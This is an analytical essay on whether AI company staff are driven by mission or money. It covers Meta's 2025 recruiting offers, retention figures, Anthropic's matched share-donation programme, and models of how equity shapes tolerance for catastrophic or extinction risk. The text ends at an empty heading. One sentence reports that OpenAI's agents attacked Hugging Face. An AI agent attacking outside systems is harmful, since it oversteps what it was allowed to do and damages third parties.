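Money and mission both gave OpenAI's staff a reason to sign the 2023 petition, so signing it didn't show which one motivated them. The summer of 2025 looked like a better test. Meta offered researchers at other AI companies huge sums to join it, and many refused. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic took the refusals as a sign that their staff cared about more than pay.

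Mission motivation is the willingness to accept lower pay, or turn down higher pay, because one values the organisation's purpose. If it is strong among AI company staff, their shares may influence them less than critics fear.

### How a shared purpose changes pay

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) sets out the standard economic model. A worker's effort determines the chance that a project succeeds. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. The worker's effort equals the bonus plus the value she places on success for its own sake.

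Suppose success is worth $6 million to the employer. One worker cares only about money, and another shares the employer's purpose and values success at $2 million, on top of any bonus. Each $1 million of bonus, or of personal value the worker places on success, raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. The table shows the employer's most profitable bonus for each worker when neither has a good alternative, and when each could take another job worth $1.25 million to her after the cost of her effort.

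| Worker | Bonus, no good alternative | Chance of success | Bonus, good alternative | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | $3 million | 30% | $5 million | 50% |
| Shares the mission | $2 million | 40% | $3 million | 50% |

Without outside offers, the motivated worker costs less and achieves more. When other employers compete for her, her bonus rises too, but it stays $2 million below her colleague's. A company with a mission must therefore still pay well in a bidding war, and high pay at Anthropic does not show that its staff care only about money. The discount has a limit, since a large enough offer should persuade her to leave.

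Besley and Ghatak cite evidence from American hospitals. For-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit ones do. When competition increased, non-profit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic results, as the model predicts.

### When high pay weakens the motive

In the model, a worker's motivation is fixed, but money may change it. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors would weaken their wish to help, an effect economists call crowding out. Mellström and Johannesson tested this in Sweden in 2008. A small payment cut the share of women willing to become donors by almost half, though it had no significant effect on men. The drop disappeared when donors could give the payment to charity.

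High pay can also change who applies. In a 2019 experiment in Uganda, Erika Deserranno varied what applicants for a new job as a village health promoter expected to earn. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants but put off the most socially motivated, who tended to stay longer and perform better. But in a 2013 study of government jobs in Mexico, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found that higher salaries attracted more capable applicants who were at least as keen on public service.

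These studies involved modest sums, so they are weak evidence of how people behave when a job might bring $10 million. They do suggest considering an AI company's newest recruits separately from its founders' generation, because the two groups expected very different rewards when they joined.

### What Meta offered

Meta was recruiting for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Most of the pay figures came from competitors or unnamed sources, and Meta disputed several of them.

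In June 2025, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. The Verge reported that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few senior recruits could get offers on that scale, and that the money was not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who had just moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had received $100 million for signing.

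Wired then reported that Meta had offered researchers pay packages of up to $300 million over four years, a figure The Decoder repeated. Meta responded that such reports misrepresented the size and structure of its offers.

Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, joined Meta for a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Fortune (2025). Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* gave a reported figure of more than $200 million for a researcher from Apple, whom Bloomberg had identified as Pang. The two figures are compatible if the money was spread over about four years.

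The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's stock did extraordinarily well. Tulloch declined, and Meta called the Journal's description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous".

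On 30 June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a memo naming eleven recruits. Seven came from OpenAI and one, the engineer Joel Pobar, from Anthropic. Pobar had previously spent eleven years at Meta. Nobody has published how many people received offers, so the refusal rate at each company is unknown.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI was paying to keep people before Meta's campaign began. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it had offered bonuses of $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to researchers considering joining Ilya Sutskever's new company. After Meta's first hires, OpenAI's research chief told staff that its leaders were revising pay, and in August OpenAI made the special awards to about 1,000 technical staff. OpenAI's head of human resources called Meta's recruiting "desperate" and "unethical", according to The Decoder.

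Altman wrote to staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". In the same message, which Wired published, he told them that OpenAI's stock had far more room to rise than Meta's. Staff who stayed could have been responding to either argument.

Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individual Anthropic employees. In the Big Technology Podcast interview *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he said Meta was trying to buy alignment with a mission, which he thought was impossible. He said that plenty of Anthropic's staff had turned Meta down and that some would not talk to Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2025). He also thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person's name.

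Refusing to match outside offers cost Anthropic less than it might seem, because its funding round that September tripled its March valuation and raised the value of everyone's existing shares without any negotiation.

### What the retention figures measure

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated how many new hires were still at each company after two years. It also compared how many engineers each company hired with how many it lost, and OODA Loop reported those figures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives a similar ratio from Zeki Data, a British company, for researchers and advanced engineers only.

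| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17, all of Google | About 2 by the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |

The two-year retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Those employees reached the two-year mark before Meta started bidding, so the figures cannot show who resisted its offers. Anthropic's retention rate was only two points higher than DeepMind's, although DeepMind's staff held ordinary Alphabet shares. DeepMind reportedly barred some British staff from joining competitors for months after leaving, which may have helped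 to keep them.

The hiring ratios depend heavily on growth, so a company that doubles in size scores far better than one that stays the same size, even if the same proportion of staff leave. Zeki put the annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combined with the ratios for 2025, those rates imply that departures came to about 7% of the year's starting headcount at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These rough estimates suggest that Anthropic did keep a larger share of its staff.

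The reason is less clear. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warned that retention is hard to assess at companies with such short histories. New employees also have yet to earn most of their equity.

Fortune (2025), citing a SignalFire study, reported that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Those who moved to Anthropic may have preferred its approach to safety, or expected a smaller company's shares to rise further. DeepMind staff told Nolan that their colleagues had left for reasons including poor morale, cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of OpenAI and Anthropic shares before a listing.

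### Whether refusing Meta proves loyalty

Staying at Anthropic turned out to pay extremely well. Press reports put the company's valuation at about $18 billion in early 2024. It was $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), $965 billion that May and about $1.5 trillion at the listing in November, Fore reported.

A hypothetical Anthropic researcher in July 2025 has $10 million of equity at the March valuation, vesting evenly over the next four years. Meta offers her $100 million in cash over the same four years, and she refuses.

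By the listing, Anthropic's valuation had risen about 24-fold. If new shares had diluted existing owners' stakes by a quarter, her grant would have been worth about $183 million, or $83 million more than Meta's offer. A third of either would have vested by then, giving her $61 million in shares or $33 million in cash. Judged by the outcome, she could have refused Meta for financial reasons alone.

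But she could not have known this in 2025. Suppose she had thought about what Anthropic might be worth by the time she could sell, and had given these odds:

| Anthropic's eventual valuation | Her estimate of the chance | Value of her equity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $0 |
| $170 billion | 40% | $21 million |
| $500 billion | 30% | $61 million |
| $1.5 trillion | 10% | $183 million |

Her expected pay from staying would have been about $45 million, so refusing Meta cost her $55 million in expected pay. To break even, she would have needed to believe the company had about a 46% chance of reaching a $1.5 trillion valuation. Few investors can have been that confident, since they had valued it at $61.5 billion four months earlier. Her refusal would then be good evidence that she wanted something other than money.

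A colleague who had joined earlier and had $30 million of unvested equity would have expected $135 million from staying, at the same odds. He should have refused Meta even if he cared only about money. An outsider therefore needs to know both the offer and the equity a person would have forfeited, and nobody appears to have published both figures for anyone who stayed at Anthropic.

Belief in the mission is also hard to separate from the expectation of financial gain. People who think AI will soon transform the economy are more likely to feel that the mission is urgent and to expect their shares to rise sharply. An employee who gave Anthropic a 50% chance of reaching a $1.5 trillion valuation would have sounded like a zealot in 2025, but would have made money by acting on that estimate.

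Researchers who turn down large offers may have reasons other than loyalty to the mission. Someone who already has $10 million may not care much about another $90 million. She may also like her colleagues, or doubt that Meta will build good models. Staff at Thinking Machines, which was less than a year old, also turned down offers that Wired put at $200 million or more.

Comparing how often staff at DeepMind and Anthropic refused offers of similar size would be a cleaner test. DeepMind's staff could not expect Alphabet's shares to rise eighteenfold, so those who refused $100 million from Meta gave up much more expected pay than Anthropic staff who did the same. If DeepMind's staff refused just as often, the prospect of a large rise in share price would explain little about why people refused.

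#### People who changed their minds

Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, about two months after the Wall Street Journal reported his refusal. The terms are not public. His refusal was evidence about one offer at one time, and a poor guide to what he would do that autumn. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he was leaving again in September 2026, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant.

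Some of Meta's recruits left within weeks, and The Decoder reported that some had returned to OpenAI. Press reports first described three departures from the new division's small core team. Meta said that only one of the three, Ethan Knight, had worked there and that the other two had never started (TechYes, copying The Verge). Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the wider division in under two months, but most were long-serving Meta employees, according to TipRanks.

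Knight stayed less than a month, so he presumably gave up most of what Meta had promised him. His departure is better evidence that money has limited influence on researchers than a refusal by someone with a large Anthropic grant, though it is only one case.

Other researchers have kept changing employers. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

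### Hiring for motivation in 2026

The people who turned down Meta are now a small part of Anthropic's staff. Half the staff had joined since February 2026, according to Kedrosky's estimate of median tenure, reported by EconoTimes. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei has worried that newer employees are coming for the wrong reasons.

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview. One candidate told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that some candidates heard it in 2025.

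Candidates can easily give the answer the company wants. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at top AI companies, so many will have prepared for this question. A Blind user who admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question may screen out honest people who care about money and let through those who hide it.

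Anthropic also refuses to negotiate pay with candidates, which at least removes a reward for bargaining hardest. Low pay would be a stronger filter, because people who cared only about money would go elsewhere. But Anthropic pays the highest salaries in AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*, and its staff costs exceed $100,000 per person per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). It may have to pay this much to hire the best researchers, but it then cannot infer much about people's motives from their accepting its offers.

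Amodei also asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He told a conference in 2024 that after five such messages "the other company gets really sick of it" and copies the practice (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). This could improve safety elsewhere even if the recruits had other motives, since rivals only need to believe that they are losing recruits because they lack the practice.

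### Loyal to the mission and in favour of speed

Even if an interview could identify people who would give up a fortune for the mission, those people would not necessarily be cautious. In Besley and Ghatak's model, motivated workers put more effort into whatever their employer is trying to achieve. If the employer's goal is to build advanced AI before less careful competitors do, they will help build it faster. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, credited Anthropic's "mission-obsessed culture" with part of its pace, when the company said it had launched more than 30 products and features in one month.

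An employee with no shares can still have a reason to oppose a pause. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her company reaches advanced AI first and 20% if its rival does, and that each is equally likely to get there first. The overall risk is 15%. If her company paused alone, it might halve its own risk to 5% but cut its chance of being first to 10%. The overall risk would then rise to 18.5%, so she would oppose the pause.

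Her vote depends on her belief that the rival is more dangerous. If she thought both companies were equally careful, with a 10% risk for each, pausing alone would lower the overall risk slightly, to 9.5%. Staff at several companies believe that their own company is the responsible one. Taking away their shares would remove one motive for believing this, but pride and loyalty would still give them others.

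Amodei reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He called a pause undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Critics think the strategy itself is the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

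The same mission can also support slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but wanted industry-wide limits on speed. The employee in the example would agree with him, because if both companies paused and halved their risk, the overall risk would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

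Taking the money also doesn't rule out caution. Shengjia Zhao was one of the seven researchers from OpenAI listed in Zuckerberg's memo. A year later he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July staff petition about slowing AI development, and added a comment warning of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

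## Shares promised to charity

Giving away shares is stronger evidence of an employee's attitude to money than an interview answer, because it can mean giving up a fortune. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the company's programme for donating equity, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The share price could still bias donors, even though they won't keep the money, because they usually want their chosen charities to receive more, which happens if the price rises before the charities sell.

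### From an intention to a sale

Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity known as the sponsor. The donor gives shares to the sponsor and cannot take them back. She takes a tax deduction straight away and later recommends which charities should get the money.

| How far the gift has gone | Can she still keep the shares? | Who gains if the price then rises |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to give | Yes | She does, and charities gain only if she follows through |
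| She has signed a binding pledge | No | The charities, and she gets a larger tax deduction |
| The shares are in a donor-advised fund | No | The charities she recommends |
| The fund or charity has sold the shares | No | Whoever bought them |

The tax deduction gives an employee a personal interest in the share price even after she makes a binding pledge. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that American donors can deduct the full market value of shares and avoid tax on the gain. Suppose she pays 40% tax on both income and gains. If she sells a share and keeps the proceeds, each extra dollar in the share price gives her 60 cents after tax. If she donates the share, each extra dollar saves her 40 cents in tax on her other income, provided she has enough income to use the deduction. Until she transfers the shares, the pledge therefore reduces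 her personal gain from a higher price by only a third.

The lock-up also stops many Anthropic employees from giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Even after a transfer, the law sets no deadline for a donor-advised fund to pay out. The charities' interest in the share price ends when the fund's sponsor sells the shares, which may be the day they arrive or, if the sponsor holds them in the hope of a further rise, years later.

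Wanting to give can also lead people to take on more risk. One Anthropic employee wrote online that many colleagues had probably used cash from earlier tender offers to exercise more options, because the tax rules would let them donate far more later if the price rose. Spending that cash on shares exposed it again to a fall in the share price.

### How the match multiplies the stake

Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate to charity. For staff who joined in 2024 or earlier, it gives three shares for each one donated, on up to half of their equity. For later hires, it gives one share for each one donated, on up to a quarter of their equity.

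Here are the results for three hypothetical employees who each have $10 million of equity:

| | No pledge | Hired by 2024, pledges half | Hired later, pledges a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Gives | $0 | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic adds | $0 | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Her own loss if the price falls 10% | $1 million | $500,000 | $750,000 |
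| Charities' loss if the price falls 10% | $0 | $2 million | $500,000 |

Leaving tax aside, the earlier hire has halved her own loss from a price fall, but the combined loss to her and the charity has risen from $1 million to $2.5 million. She now cares more about the price if she values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of her own money. For the later hire, the threshold is 50 cents.

Those thresholds also determine whether the pledge was worth making. The earlier hire gave up $5 million so that charities would get $20 million, and that makes sense only if she values a charitable dollar at 25 cents or more. So an employee who pledged purely for the good the money would do probably has a stronger interest in the share price than before, while someone who pledged to impress colleagues or for the tax deduction may have a weaker one.

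According to Canelakes, the technology news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion at a share price of $95. These totals imply that about $15 billion of the pledges qualify for three-for-one matching and $8 billion for one-for-one.

At the same price, the staff's options and RSUs were worth about $266 billion. Staff have therefore promised less than a tenth of that amount, although some intend to give more than the match covers. Across the workforce as a whole, the programme has reduced personal financial interests only slightly and created a separate charitable interest of $76 billion.

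#### What it costs shareholders

Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that, before the listing, Anthropic told prospective investors it had recorded a non-cash expense for this giving. This kind of expense lowers reported profit, although no money leaves the company. The other shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares now represents a smaller part of the business. TechCrunch estimates that the match will take about 560 million shares, or roughly 3% of Anthropic.

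AsiaOne reported that the matching shares are Class N stock. According to Anthropic's registration statement, these shares have the same economic rights as ordinary ones but generally no vote. A charity that receives them gains if the share price rises but cannot use them to vote for a more cautious board.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the offer price. At $83 a share, the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the extra shares, the fund would more than double to about $148 billion. Anyone who cares about the good causes it supports therefore has a particularly strong reason to want the company to reach that price.

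### The co-founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge is not binding, and the company does not match it. Canelakes quotes the registration statement, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with timing, amounts and recipients still undecided.

The co-founders' shares were worth about $99 billion in October 2026 at the latest private price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The 80% they had pledged to charity, then worth nearly $80 billion, was worth $112 billion by the listing a month later. The higher share price added over $30 billion on paper for the causes the founders will choose, though they had promised nothing more.

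If a co-founder keeps the promise, he will have about $4 billion of his $19.9 billion left. Based on those shares alone, his stake in his own judgement falls from the $400 million calculated earlier to $80 million, which is still about 90 times the senior manager's in the same example.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he sees reasons for AI donors to act more urgently. Until the shares are transferred, outsiders have to judge the pledge by whether they trust the founders.

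Giving away shares also need not reduce the founders' control, because their voting majority comes from a separate share with no economic rights. Fore quotes a January letter in which Dario Amodei wrote that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the 80% pledge covers only wealth.

### Why a donor may want a high valuation more

A second $10 million usually changes a person's life much less than the first. The benefit of donating to save lives falls more slowly as the amount grows, because there are many more people to help. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the first $10 million saves 2,000 people and the second may save nearly as many.

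A donor may therefore accept a gamble that a selfish owner would refuse. Suppose an early release is equally likely to turn $10 million of shares into $20 million or $4 million, an average of $12 million. A selfish owner who values each doubling of her wealth equally should refuse, because the fall to $4 million would hurt her more than the rise to $20 million would help. A donor who counts lives saved, at $5,000 per life, should accept, because the average number rises from 2,000 to 2,400. So giving away the shares could make her less cautious about the company's value.

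The argument is weaker when many donors grow rich from the same stock. If Anthropic's price doubles, all their gifts double in value at once, and the best charities may not be able to use the extra money as effectively. Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that connects funders with scientific projects, told AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Global health programmes could probably absorb billions more, but a small research field could run out of good projects much sooner.

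A donor who wants to save lives should also count the lives that a reckless release could end. Suppose a faster release raises the share price by 10%, adding $7.6 billion to the value of the pledged and matched shares. At $5,000 per life saved, that would save about 1.5 million people. An extra extinction risk of 1 in 5,000 would cancel the benefit, because it equals 1.6 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive, even without counting future generations. On these numbers, a consistent altruist would reject any release that she thought added more risk than that.

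Nobody can measure the risk from a release precisely. If an employee who has promised her shares to charity slightly underestimates it, the charitable gain can make a dangerous release look right to her. Her good intentions may also make the error easier to excuse. In experiments that Scott Wiltermuth published in 2011, people were more likely to cheat when another person would share the gains than when they would keep everything. The sums were tiny and the cheating was deliberate, so the findings are only weak evidence about honest misjudgement at an AI company.

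### Whether one person's shares add anything

In the exchange over Joe Carlsmith's equity, an Anthropic employee told Adam Scholl that, because colleagues had pledged shares to charity, they would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed even if they held no shares themselves.

The estimate is plausible. If the price fell by 10%, the pledged and matched shares would lose $7.6 billion. The earlier hire in the example, whose gift and match total $20 million, would account for $2 million of that loss, or about one 3,800th. But she may care about only some of the causes her colleagues support.

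| Share of colleagues' gifts going to causes she values | Loss to those causes from colleagues' shares | Loss from her own gift and match | Her part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $7.6 billion | $2 million | 0.03% |
| 1% | $76 million | $2 million | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | $7.6 million | $2 million | 21% |

The reply therefore works better for someone who shares her colleagues' priorities than for someone with unusual ones. It also depends on colleagues honouring their pledges and choosing good charities.

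If the reply is right, the conflict of interest is harder to remove, because giving up one's own shares is not enough. People outside the company who hope to receive the money may also want the price to rise. That interest would end if the donor-advised funds and charities sold their shares. They would then lose nothing if Anthropic slowed down, though they would also miss any later rise in the price.

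### When a donor objects or resigns

The clearest effect of a pledge is to weaken an employee's personal motive to keep quiet. If she has transferred half her shares to a donor-advised fund, she loses half as much of her own wealth when her warning lowers the share price. This reduces her overall motive to keep quiet if she is indifferent to what happens to the charities, or if the fund has already sold the shares.

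The match can greatly increase the amount charities lose when an employee resigns. The engineer in the earlier example forfeits $720,000 of unvested equity if she leaves after two years. Suppose she works at Anthropic on the older terms and has pledged half of that equity. Shares that never vest cannot go to charity, so the causes she supports would lose both the pledged shares and Anthropic's match.

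| What her resignation costs | Without a pledge | With half pledged at three for one |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | $720,000 | $360,000 |
| Charities | $0 | $1,440,000 |
| Total | $720,000 | $1,800,000 |

If it takes $5,000 to save a life, the charities would lose enough money to save 288 people. An employee who doubts that her work is safe could sincerely see this as a reason to stay for two more years, and her colleagues would probably respect her for it. She might find it harder to leave than someone who would have spent the money on a bigger house.

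A pledge also doesn't change the equity an employee keeps, her salary or her loyalty to colleagues. The employee who answered Scholl had second thoughts about pledging half, having come to think that political donations, which the match and the tax deduction don't cover, might do more good. An employee who wants to pay for a campaign to slow AI development may therefore prefer to keep her shares, and the campaign's budget would then also depend on Anthropic's share price until she sold them.

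## Whether owning shares gives staff a reason to avoid catastrophe

Whatever an employee hopes to gain from her shares, for herself or for charity, she could also lose in a disaster. Defenders of equity pay argue that this makes staff careful:

1. A catastrophe caused by the company's AI would make its shares worthless.
2. Staff who own shares want them to keep their value.
3. Staff therefore have a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.
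4. This reason outweighs what they would gain from moving faster.

If all four premises are true, people with large holdings should be the least likely to take reckless risks. Few people would dispute the second premise. Whether the first is true depends on the kind of disaster, and whether the fourth is true depends on the size of the gain and the risk.

| Kind of disaster | Example | Effect on the shares |
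|---|---|---|
| An accident that harms the company | An AI agent destroys customers' data, and they leave | A large fall, perhaps to zero |
| A disaster that harms mainly outsiders | Someone uses an AI model to start an epidemic | A fall to zero at most, and little or none if nobody traces the cause |
| Human extinction | An AI system that nobody can control kills everyone | Worthless, like everything else |

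### How much risk an owner would accept

Suppose moving faster would raise the value of an employee's shares by a fraction g, but add a probability p of a disaster that makes them worthless. If the shares are worth W today, speed leaves her with (1 + g)W if all goes well and nothing if it doesn't. An owner who cares only about the average outcome is called risk-neutral. She prefers speed when

(1 − p)(1 + g)W > W

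which rearranges to

p < g / (1 + g)

If speed adds 20% to the value of an employee's shares, and a catastrophe would make them worthless, she accepts any risk of catastrophe below 16.7%, or one in six. With $44 million in shares and a 10% risk, for example, speeding up gives her an average of $47.5 million. At a 20% risk the average is $42.2 million, so she would rather go slowly.

W cancels out, so a colleague with $2 million has the same limit. The limit rises with the size of the gain, from 4.8% for a gain of 5% to 50% if speed would double the share price.

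#### Counting the owner's life

Some disasters would also kill her. If she values her own life at L, in addition to her shares, the limit becomes

p < gW / ((1 + g)W + L)

The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.2 million for 2023 when it weighed the costs and benefits of safety measures. Such figures are based on how much money people will give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. Including this value lowers the limit for the employee with $44 million from 16.7% to 13.3%. The department's 2025 figure of $14.2 million lowers it to 13.1%.

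These official values are too low here. They are based on people with ordinary incomes facing tiny risks, and hardly anyone would accept a one in eight chance of death for a few million dollars. If the employee values her life at $200 million, an invented but more plausible figure, the most risk she would accept is 3.5%.

#### Counting harm to other people

A purely self-interested owner ignores what everyone else could lose. Suppose speed again adds 20%, or $300 billion, to a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing. A disaster would wipe out the $1.8 trillion company and do further damage outside it. For society as a whole, the highest risk of disaster worth accepting is the $300 billion gain divided by everything that would be lost.

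| Damage outside the company | Highest risk worth taking for society |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| $5 trillion | 4.4% |
| $50 trillion | 0.6% |
| Extinction, with 8 billion lives at $13.2 million each | About 1 in 350,000 |

Applying the American value to the whole world is debatable, but a value a tenth as large would still give a limit of about 1 in 35,000. Neither figure includes future generations.

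The table leaves out what outsiders gain from faster progress, such as cheaper services or getting new medicines sooner. If outsiders gained $3 trillion, ten times as much as shareholders, the limit for the $5 trillion disaster would rise to 34%, and shareholders would be too cautious rather than too bold. For extinction, the limit would still be only about 1 in 32,000.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar gap in a model of two competitors racing to build AGI. Even a competitor that fully counts its own losses releases its system too early, because it ignores the equal losses to its rival.

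Anthropic has a legal duty to balance profit against the interests of people it affects, which covers some of this harm. But the duty doesn't fix how much weight each gets, and it doesn't change what an employee's own shares are worth to her.

#### Aversion to risk

Most people are risk-averse about their life savings. Suppose the employee has $5 million outside the company as well as her $44 million in shares, and values each doubling of her wealth equally. Again leaving her life out of the calculation, she would accept a risk of at most 6.7% for the same 20% gain, compared with 16.7% if she were risk-neutral. With only $1 million outside the company, her limit would be 4.5%.

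This supports the argument, but less strongly as staff sell their shares. If she first sold half her shares and put the money in the bank, her limit would rise to 12.6%, ignoring tax. Selling reduces her financial interest in speed, but it also reduces her fear of losing everything. Risk aversion also restrains people less if they plan to give their money away.

### Owners cannot lose more than they own

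When a disaster harms mainly outsiders, a shareholder loses at most the value of her shares. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed people and companies too poor to pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because a court cannot take more than he has. He will then take too little care, and may also take up dangerous activities he would avoid if he had to pay in full.

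In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company whose assets are smaller than the harm instead minimises the cost of care plus its expected payment, which is less than the expected harm.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could cause a $5 trillion disaster, and a $20 billion safety measure would cut the chance of it from 3% to 2%. The measure is worth $50 billion to society but only $10 billion to the shareholders, who can lose no more than the company's value, so they would rather not pay for it. An employee with $44 million in shares would bear $880,000 of the cost and gain $440,000 in protection.

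So far the example has assumed strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the $20 billion measure, buying it would free the company from its whole expected payment of $30 billion (3% of $1 trillion), so shareholders would want it. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can therefore lead a company to take proper care even when it could not pay for all the harm. But courts would have to know what proper care is for a technology that changes every few months.

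Shavell also considers compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can't, insurance may make the company more careless. Criminal penalties could deter an individual whose shareholding is too small to restrain her, though they are costly to impose.

#### How much the companies could pay

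Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thought Alphabet and Meta easily could but many start-ups could not. Anthropic, then valued at around $60 billion, was a doubtful case.

Anthropic could now pay that bill in cash. Mowshowitz calculated from its registration statement that it had $131 billion on hand. Because it has grown, it could be made to pay for far larger accidents, which strengthens the case that equity restrains staff. But it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers would presumably compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

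Trout came to doubt that limited assets were the main problem. In the simple model, owners care only about what they have today, but Sam Altman and Elon Musk also care about future profits and winning. Trout doubted that either would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents.

A government rescue would weaken the restraint further. Trout thinks a rescue is increasingly likely as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. If it left shareholders with 40% of their money, the risk-neutral owner's limit would rise from 16.7% to 27.8%. But an angry public might want the government to close the company instead.

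### What shares add when everyone would die

An employee with no shares already has a strong reason to avoid extinction, because she would lose her life, her family and everything else she cares about. If she gains nothing from speed, she should refuse any added risk. Shares give her more to lose, but they also pay her for taking the risk, and under the formula the payment has the larger effect.

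| Value of her shares | Highest extinction risk she accepts, valuing her life at $13.2 million | Valuing her life at $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% |
| $2 million | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| $10 million | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| $44 million | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| $19.9 billion, an Anthropic co-founder's stake | 16.7% | 16.5% |

When the catastrophe is extinction, then, owning more shares gives an employee a selfish reason to accept more risk, not less. The last row is the least realistic, because a billionaire would surely value his life at more than $200 million. Caring about other people also lowers the risk an employee would accept. If the employee with $44 million valued the lives of her partner and two children as highly as her own, at $200 million each, her limit would fall to 1%.

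*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes wrong on the scale of human civilisation. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

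Those are estimates of the total risk, while the limits apply to the risk that speed adds. If moving faster raised the risk from 15% to 18%, an employee with $44 million who valued her life at $200 million would be only just willing to accept the extra three percentage points, though almost everyone without shares would be worse off.

### Selling before the disaster

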